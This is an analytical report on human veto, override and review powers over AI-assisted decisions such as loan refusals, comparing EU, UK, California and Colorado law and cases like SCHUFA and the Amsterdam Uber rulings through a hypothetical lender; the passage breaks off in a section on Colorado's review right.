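# Human veto and review authority over AI-assisted decisions: legal status and governance

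## Human review and the power to block an AI-assisted decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and benefit offices use AI systems to recommend decisions about individual people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview or which claim to pay. Many of them have a person, the reviewer, examine the case, with the power to block or change the recommendation before it takes effect. An AI-assisted decision is one in which somebody uses an AI system's output and a human has some part. In several legal systems, the reviewer's involvement affects which rules apply to the decision, and some laws require a reviewer.

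Having a reviewer does not by itself make decisions better, which is the main point of *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. The reviewer may lack the time or standing to disagree with the system, and the organisation may still point to the reviewer when someone asks who was responsible. Anyone who sets up or assesses a review needs to know exactly what the reviewer can do, to what, and when.

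A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the terms. A consumer lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A model scores them and recommends refusing 2,000. Of these recommended refusals, 200 are wrong, meaning the lender would have granted the loan if it had applied its own criteria correctly to the true facts. The lender does not know how many are wrong, or which ones. Its reviewers see every recommended refusal but none of the 8,000 applications that the model recommends accepting, so they cannot correct any mistakes among those.

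Suppose the lender bought the model from a software firm. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, would make the firm the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The lender would be the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A lender that built a model itself and put it into service under its own name would be both. The reviewer depends on both companies. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm can supply a button that blocks a refusal, but only the lender can give its staff enough time to read the file before they decide whether to press it.

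### What a reviewer can do, and to what

A review stage is a defined point at which a human examines a recommended or completed decision before it takes effect, or while the organisation can still undo it. The EDPS considers the time before the output takes effect the critical period, because a person can still prevent the harm then. Reviewers can have several different powers at this stage, but organisations often call them all "override".

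| Power | What it acts on | When | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | One recommended decision | Before it takes effect | The refusal letter stays unsent and the application stays open |
| Override | The system's output in one case | Usually before it takes effect; afterwards it is a reversal | The reviewer grants the loan |
| Appeal | One decision already in effect | After the applicant learns of it and objects | Someone looks again at a refusal the lender has sent |
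| Escalation | One case, or a pattern of cases | Whenever the reviewer's own powers run out | The reviewer passes the matter to the head of credit |
| Stop control | The whole system | At any time while it is in use | The model makes no recommendations until someone restarts it |

A veto blocks the system's decision without replacing it, so a lender that gives its reviewers only a veto has to name the person who then decides whether the applicant gets the money. Otherwise the file sits in a queue, and the applicant can hardly tell a blocked refusal from a slow one. An override replaces the system's outcome with a different one. Article 14 covers several of these acts by requiring that the people assigned to oversight be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation.

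An appeal differs from both because the applicant has to start it. The reviewers look at all 2,000 recommended refusals, whereas an appeal reaches only applicants who know they have something to object to and make the effort to do so. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware that an automated system played a part in the decision about them. An appeal also comes after the refusal, when the applicant may already have lost the flat or borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate.

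The stop control acts on the whole system. Article 14 lists it separately from the power over single outputs, as a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, also has a separate entry for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. If a reviewer notices that the model treats parental leave as unemployment, she can veto each refusal made on that ground, but the model will keep making the same error. Halting the model would stop the errors, but it would also delay the 8,000 applications that the model recommends accepting, and that is a lot of responsibility for one junior employee.

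The reviewer usually escalates the pattern to someone with wider powers. The EDPS checklist includes a formal escalation route, with a documented tie-breaker for cases where two overseers disagree, or where a human disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its output. According to the same document, if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, an organisation should not put it into production until the underlying risks have been dealt with.

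### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe a human reviewer as "in the loop" or "on the loop". The first phrase has at least three origins, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026): aviation, where the human has to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses serve as training data.

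The phrase "human in the loop" is still used loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that it can mean an annotator from whom a learning system repeatedly requests labels, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Related phrases also vary in meaning. In its 2020 model framework for AI governance, Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treated "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms for a human who supervises and can take control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the two, and its person over the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. A policy that promises a "human in the loop" is therefore of little use unless its reader also knows what happens when the human does nothing.

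Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they can step in to prevent, modify or override one. Baum and Laux call this involvement corrective and compare the person to a switch. Singapore's 2020 definition of "in the loop" is similar, since it covers decisions that cannot go ahead without "affirmative actions by the human".

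The lender could set up its software either to hold each refusal letter until a reviewer clicks "confirm" or to send it after 48 hours unless a reviewer clicks "block". Reviewers might see almost identical screens and do the same reading in both versions. But if the whole review team were ill for a month, the "confirm" version would leave 2,000 letters unsent, and the 1,800 people the lender was right to refuse would wait along with the 200 it was wrong to refuse. The "block" version would send all 2,000 letters, including the 200 wrong ones.

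The reviewer can stop the refusal from taking effect in both versions, by withholding confirmation in one and pressing "block" in the other. If the reviewer does nothing, the refusal takes effect only in the second. Baum and Laux find the same difference between two levels of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux see this as a change in kind, although on the scale it is one more increment of machine authority. The month of flu suggests they are right.

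How long the reviewer takes does not affect the classification. If the lender collected refusals all week and released them on Friday after a batch review, the reviewers could still stop any letter before it took effect, so Baum and Laux would class this with real-time monitoring. A manager who reads last month's log is also on the loop, but asynchronously in their terms, because she can adjust the model's threshold for future months but cannot stop letters that have already gone out. Appeals seem to fit this scheme rather badly, since they come after a decision has taken effect and can still change it. Perhaps the simplest solution is to treat an appeal as a new decision process with its own gate.

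Whether a human is in the loop also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. At the lender with the "confirm" button, only refusals have a human in the loop. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes similar mixtures for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps. One arrangement requires human approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, and leaves the rest to the agent. An organisation can truthfully say that its process has a human in the loop even if this is true of only a small part of it.

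Neither in-the-loop nor on-the-loop control is safe by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and as prone to rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high. On-the-loop control is faster, but it relies on reviewers staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. The lender could therefore send out a wrong refusal because a reviewer confirmed it without reading it, or because nobody read it within the 48 hours.

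### In the loop without overseeing anything

Baum and Laux's most contestable claim is that a person who rubber-stamps decisions can be in the loop and provide no oversight. They define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the AI system's risks substantially. Oversight in this sense means correcting a process from outside it, whereas someone whose click the process needs in order to run is, in making that click, part of the process. So an employee who must press "confirm" 2,000 times a month, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux draw the legal conclusion that a well-designed on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than the bare human presence that the wording of EU data protection law appears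 to call for.

Part of this is true by definition. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles at once, so their account can include a reviewer at the "confirm" button who oversees the decision by reading the file, telephoning the applicant and then withholding confirmation. They insist only that the roles are distinct and conflict with each other. The reviewer must keep the letters moving while also doubting them, and familiarity with the work may leave her without the distance that doubting requires.

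The practical part of the claim holds even if one rejects the definition. A log of 2,000 confirmations is evidence that 2,000 clicks took place, not that anyone would have caught a bad case. Conversely, Baum and Laux note that a vigilant reviewer's attention has value even when she lets a sound refusal letter through unchanged, because she would have stopped a defective one.

A formal power to override an algorithm can be unusable in practice, as it was in the Polish public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. The EDPS recounts that client advisors had the authority to override the classification, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides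 because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The EDPS concludes that the advisors were functionally unable to intervene meaningfully. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the real ability to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisors formally had the first but lacked much of the rest, which a causal diagram of the process would not have shown.

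Baum and Laux suggest two remedies when one person has to be both gate and overseer. The organisation can design the system to bring out disagreement between the reviewer's judgment and an independent benchmark, or it can add a second, structurally independent overseer at another level.

### Beyond the single case

That second overseer often works in the compliance function, whose staff advise on law and policy, check that they are followed, and are separate from the people running the business. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compliance oversight from real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts single outputs, and from systemic oversight, in which developers or designers watch the system's behaviour over many cases and may retrain it. In the paper's example, a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order the retraining of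 a model. At the lender, the reviewer sees a single file, while the compliance officer sees, or should see, the pattern across files. The parental-leave error would probably look like bad luck in any one application, but someone who saw it in forty would probably recognise a fault.

These levels also correspond to different kinds of approval, which are easy to confuse because people call them all "approved". A veto applies to one case and determines only whether that applicant's refusal takes effect. A certificate applies to a product. Under the AI Act, conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, and the provider uses the CE marking to indicate that it does. A deployment authorisation is permission to use a system for a stated purpose, as when the lender's board lets the model make recommendations on consumer loans.

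## When human involvement changes which law applies

A reviewer can also affect which legal rules govern a decision. The EU, the UK and California all have special rules for significant decisions that an organisation leaves to a machine, and those rules don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved. In EU and UK data protection law, a decision is "solely automated" when no human has a meaningful part in it. A refused applicant has extra rights against the lender if the refusal was solely automated, but mostly does not if a reviewer really took part. The lender therefore has an interest in saying that its reviewers have a meaningful part in its decisions, and the applicant may have an interest in disproving this.

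### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, an explanatory note at the front of the regulation, gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

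Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treats it as a prohibition. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that an organisation can breach the article even if the person affected never invokes it. The three exceptions are solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

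An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include at least the same three.

A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision. If a reviewer is really involved before the lender refuses the loan, the refusal falls outside Article 22. If nobody is involved, the lender needs one of the three exceptions, and under any of them a refused applicant can ask for a human review afterwards, as a form of appeal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, does not accept token review here either. Under its guidance, as quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the reviewer must have the "appropriate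 authority and capability to change the decision".

A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary". A lender that could pay people to read the files may struggle to show that it needs to automate refusals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to let organisations use this exception even where a human could have taken the decision. That change would remove one of the main legal reasons for having a reviewer, so anyone relying on Article 22 would benefit from checking whether the EU has adopted it.

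### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks and other firms a score predicting whether a consumer will meet her payments. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a solely automated decision.

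The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 sets three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The judges considered this condition met because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with too low a score "in almost all cases".

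The second step matters most for anyone setting up a review. The judges looked for automation in how the score was made and did not ask what happened at the bank. A bank employee's signature on the refusal would have come too late, because on this view SCHUFA had already made the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, since the humans followed the score almost every time. That is a fair reading, though the judgment does not describe what any bank employee did.

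The judges were worried about a gap in protection that would leave applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation of their score. If a score counted only as preparation for somebody else's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

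SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

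It is less clear how far this applies to the lender in the running example. If the lender also buys scores from a credit agency and refuses nearly everyone who scores badly, the judgment applies almost directly. If it relies only on the model it bought and runs itself, the same company produces the score and refuses the loan. The applicant then at least knows whom to ask, and the argument about a gap is much weaker. But the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on a third company, so a cautious lender would not assume that a reviewer at the end of the process is enough if a low score nearly always means refusal.

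### Uber's fraud team

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on what counts as human involvement when reviewers do exist. It gave three linked judgments on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of the Uber cases, the company had accused drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached those decisions.

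Uber said that software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to a summary by the law firm De Clercq. The court of first instance accepted this as meaningful human intervention, but the appeal court disagreed. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the appeal judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated.

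Uber lost because it could not show that its staff had really investigated. The appeal judges do not seem to have objected to the procedure itself. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports that the team worked in Kraków and that nobody heard the drivers. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The same summary ends by calling the human intervention meaningful, which contradicts its own account of the reasoning and those of Fountain Court and Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for living and working conditions. The trade news site TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. BDK Advokati, a law firm, notes that the court found for three of the four drivers.

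The finding that human review was little more than symbolic concerned Uber's account closures. In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court repeated that human involvement must be more than a token act and ordered Ola to give its drivers more information. People often describe the two rulings together as a finding of symbolic review, which overstates the Ola ruling.

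Whether a decision is solely automated can also affect the right to an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, explains that the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. On that reading, if a company's reviewers are really involved, Article 22 does not apply and the company does not have to explain its algorithm under Article 15. Austria's data protection authority took a wider view in 2020, granting such a request although the decision was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian position because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes. That position is persuasive, since an applicant may need to know how the model scored her to judge whether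 the reviewer did more than agree with it.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber just under €825 million in another case involving Article 22. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the French regulator, the CNIL, worked on it with the Dutch authority. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber says it will appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It also says that fraud suspensions are usually brief and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

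Even if Uber is right about the permanent removals, it would still have a problem with the temporary ones, because the authority treated a suspension as a significant decision in its own right. A suspended driver cannot earn, and a human who reviews the case a week later, before the suspension becomes permanent, was not involved in the decision that stopped the income. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that automatically freezes a customer's credit line and only then sends the file to a reviewer.

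### The UK since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

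Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. It also bars organisations from basing solely automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. For other significant decisions that are solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

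A UK lender whose model uses only income and repayment history can therefore refuse loans without human involvement if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and puts the four safeguards in place. Real human review mainly determines whether this lender owes the safeguards, whereas in the EU it can determine whether a refusal is lawful.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. It was still marked as a consultation draft in mid-June, so a final version may have been published since. Parliament's new wording does not seem to have changed the ICO's view of reviewers much. In 2019, the ICO had already written that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and must weigh and interpret it.

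The ICO's requirements cover reviewers' knowledge, their power to change a decision, and how they carry out the review. Inside Privacy reports that, under the draft guidance, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. One test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment published alongside the draft, is whether a human can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The reviewer also has to consider whether the system's result was appropriate and not simply apply it. In the ICO's example of a review that passes, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to take forward.

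Building the system does not count as involvement in its decisions. A credit expert at the lender might spend months choosing which factors the model considers, but the ICO points out that design happens long before any real decision about a person, so it cannot alter a specific outcome. According to Inside Privacy, the draft guidance excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. The lender could therefore probably program an automatic refusal for applicants under 18 without taking a solely automated decision in the ICO's sense, but the exclusion would not cover a model that weighs forty factors.

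### California's three-part test

California reaches a similar result through its definition of automated decision-making technology. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations on this technology under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and the California Office of Administrative Law gave them final approval in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions about consumers have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

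According to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the CPPA's regulations cover any technology that runs computations on people's personal data and completely or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, and must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information. The reviewer must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that information, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

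These are close to the ICO's three criteria, but in California they are part of the regulation itself, so a business can check its process against them without waiting for guidance. The employment law firm Littler advises its clients that if the process meets all three, these rules don't apply to the technology at all. Littler also warns that the rules may cover simple tools, such as an algorithm that screens out job applicants who lack a certificate. The ICO would probably see that algorithm as merely applying a human's rule. When businesses complained during the consultation that the definitions were too broad, the California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed, replying in its *FSOR Appendix B* that they were within its authority and tailored to the purposes of the act.

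A real lender would first have to check whether the regulations apply to its loan files, because the California act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law governs. The comparison below assumes they do.

### Two reviewers at the lender

Suppose the lender holds each refusal until someone confirms it, and tries two ways of handling the 2,000 recommended refusals it gets each month.

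The first reviewer opens a batch of 100 names with their scores, selects them all and clicks "confirm". Each batch takes her ten minutes, or six seconds per applicant, so she finishes the month's refusals in three hours and twenty minutes. She has taken the training course and is allowed to remove any name from the list.

The second reviewer opens each file, reads the application and bank statements, looks at why the model scored the applicant low, and telephones if something seems odd. At twenty minutes a file, reviewing the month's refusals takes about 667 hours, so the lender needs four or five such reviewers.

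| Test | Approves batches | Examines each file |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably solely automated, so the lender needs an exception | Probably outside Article 22, unless the score in effect settles the outcome |
| UK | Solely automated, so the lender owes the four safeguards | Outside Articles 22A to 22D if she understands the model and can change the result |
| California | Fails, because she does not analyse the output | Passes if she can interpret the score and has authority to change the result |

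The batch reviewer has the knowledge and power that the UK and California tests require, but she fails the tests because of how she uses them. The lender cannot fix this with more training or a more senior job title.

The file reviewer's position under EU law is uncertain. Of the 2,000 recommended refusals, 1,800 are correct, so a perfect reviewer would confirm 90% of them. If the lender improved its model until only 20 were wrong, she would confirm 99%. That would start to look like a low score leading to refusal "in almost all cases", even though she has read every page. It would be strange for careful decisions to count as solely automated because the model had improved. The more sensible reading of SCHUFA is probably that the answer depends on whether the lender relies on the score or on the reviewer's own assessment of the file, but the CJEU did not have to decide this. Until it does,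 the lender would be wise to record what its reviewers looked at besides the score and when this changed the result, which is the kind of evidence Uber could not show the court in Amsterdam.

Neither reviewer sees the 8,000 applications that the model recommends accepting. If the lender accepts them automatically, no human is involved in those decisions, which plausibly have legal effects because they lead to loan contracts. Few accepted applicants are likely to complain, although some might object to the amount or the interest rate. The law classifies each decision separately, so even if the lender reviews its refusals very well, it probably still makes thousands of solely automated decisions a month and needs an exception in the EU or the safeguards in the UK. The ICO found the same mixture of human and automated decisions at employers whose managers weighed up the high-scoring candidates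 and barely looked at the rest.

The type of button the lender installs also matters. If it chose one that sends a refusal after 48 hours unless someone blocks it, every refusal that went out unread would be a solely automated decision, even if reviewers examined other cases carefully.

### The incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer

These rules seem to reward token human review. The lender's batch reviewer spends half a day a month clicking through decisions. If nobody looks closely, the lender can claim that a human took every decision and avoid the cost of the safeguards. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, says the word "solely" in Article 22 "has long been a concern" for this sort of reason.

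Official figures on automated decision-making appear to depend heavily on how organisations describe their systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead. It also cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep a human involved. This may underestimate how common it is, because the ICO's own recruitment report found that most employers thought they were using decision support while the evidence pointed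 to solely automated decisions.

Regulators do not exempt decisions that receive only nominal human review. The ICO says employers can either make sure a human is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards. A lender that relies on batch approval has done neither, so it still has every obligation it would have had without the approvals. The Amsterdam appeal ruling supports this view. Under SCHUFA, a firm whose score determines the result also cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by leaving the last step to a customer's staff.

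This answer is convincing as a statement of the law but weaker in practice, because someone has to find out that the human review was cursory. An applicant who receives a letter from "the credit team" cannot see that the team spent six seconds on her case. If courts follow the Amsterdam reading of Article 15, she has no right to information about the model's logic unless the decision was solely automated, which is what she is trying to establish. The Uber drivers got their information only on appeal, after a first court had accepted the company's description of its process. Applicants do get some help from the GDPR, which makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating compliance, and the appeal judges held the lack of evidence against Uber. A fine of €825 million, if it survives the appeal, presumably also makes organisations take the rules more seriously.

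The UK has reduced the incentive to disguise automated decisions in a different way, by making it less work to be open about them. A UK lender can now admit that it automates its refusals and offer the four safeguards to everyone it turns down. If one refused applicant in twenty asked for a human, staff would have 100 files a month to review. Reading them properly would take about 33 hours, compared with 667 hours for every refusal. However, most of the 200 people whom the model wrongly refuses would probably never ask.

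Real review can also disadvantage applicants, because someone whose reviewer read the file carefully and still got it wrong has no right under these articles to contest the result. The ICO suggests that meaningful involvement can "work as its own safeguard", which is true only to the extent that reviewers catch mistakes. The lender can still offer a second review to everyone it refuses, and this is probably the safest course if it is unsure how its own review would be classified. Colorado's law on AI decisions and the oversight duty in the EU AI Act require human involvement, whereas these rules only relax when a human is involved.

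## Laws that require a reviewer with power to change the outcome

Under the data protection rules described so far, a lender can often do without a reviewer if it accepts extra duties. Some other laws give companies less choice. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply or use high-risk systems to arrange human oversight of the system as a whole. Colorado lets a person who has been turned down ask for a human to review the decision. In California and Arizona, only a doctor may issue certain health-insurance denials. These laws separately govern how a system works, what happened in one person's case, and who may decide, so a company can comply with one and still breach another.

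### The AI Act: oversight of a system

The lender's scoring model would be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. Under Article 14(4), in the European Commission's text, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
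- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it.

The last two are the override and the stop control from the start of this report, and they are of little use without the others. For example, a reviewer has no particular reason to reverse the model's refusal of a self-employed plumber if they don't know that the software firm never tested it on self-employed applicants.

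Article 14 is mostly about system design, and good design does not guarantee that the person overseeing the system is competent. Article 26(2) therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Polish employment advisors had the necessary authority but received little support.

Neither article requires anyone to review a particular refusal. The lender could appoint one trained credit officer who monitors the refusal rates, checks a sample of files each week, and can override any result or halt the model. If that is proportionate to the risks, the lender may comply even though nobody reads most of the 2,000 refusals. The articles also don't entitle a refused applicant to a second look at her own case. She would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, if it applies to her refusal.

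Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these people are in the loop.

Suppose a stadium lawfully scans 40,000 visitors and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand, or 40 people. A checker who catches 80% of false matches misses eight. A second checker who is equally good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, reduces the eight to one or two. But if the second checker always follows the first one's answer, eight people still get stopped. The benefit depends on the checks being independent, which is harder to arrange than a second signature. The requirement also has a large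 exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty. It does not apply in those areas when it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The lender does not have to comply with any of this yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment or deciding who gets public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as a medical device or a lift.

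The postponement helps companies that did not want to pay for compliance before the technical standards were ready, but not job applicants whom badly supervised systems screen out in the meantime. Even after 2027, a rejected applicant will depend on a regulator to notice the poor oversight. The regulator can fine the deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine does not reverse the rejection.

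### Colorado: review of one person's outcome

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) focuses first on the person who has had a bad outcome. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that the state never put into operation. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the legislature's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

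The act applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. To meet this test, the system's output has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and has to affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

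A decision can therefore fall under the act even if a human makes it. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes the act as having "no categorical human-review exception". The UK and Californian tests treat the lender's batch reviewer and its careful file reviewer very differently, but in Colorado the lender would have the same duties with either, because the model's score affects the result in both cases.

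The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, asked the state to exempt decisions in which a human exercises independent judgment, even if the human frequently agrees with the system. It argued that the test should be whether the person has the practical ability and authority to override the output. The proposal has some merit because an exemption would reward companies that pay for real review before the decision. But it would also recreate the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer and describe her as independent.

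Under Colorado's rules, however, having a human reviewer does not appear to be enough to take a company outside the act. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may materially influence a decision under the adopted rules if the person responsible for the decision reviews its output, or if the tool filters or narrows what that person considers. The firm gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the candidates an AI tool has ranked highest. A company might still fall outside the act if the facts show that a decision was independent, and the firm advises employers to document how people reach their decisions in case they need to show this.

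California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply only where no human is sufficiently involved in the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business covered by these rules must generally let people either opt out of ADMT or appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. By contrast, Colorado requires a later human review even if a human was involved earlier.

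The act's coverage has some odd gaps. It has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so a small charity that lends money could owe the same duties as a large bank. Yet Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law believes the act does not apply to state and local governments, although the department encourages them to comply voluntarily. A person refused a benefit by a county office may therefore have no right to review, even though benefits are on the statutory list. The act also generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including many hospitals and health insurers.

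### What "meaningful human review" requires

The right arises when a person receives an adverse outcome, which can be a refusal or an offer on materially worse terms than similar people receive, if those terms are likely to limit or effectively deny access. A few of the lender's 8,000 accepted applicants might therefore also qualify, if the model set an interest rate they could not realistically pay.

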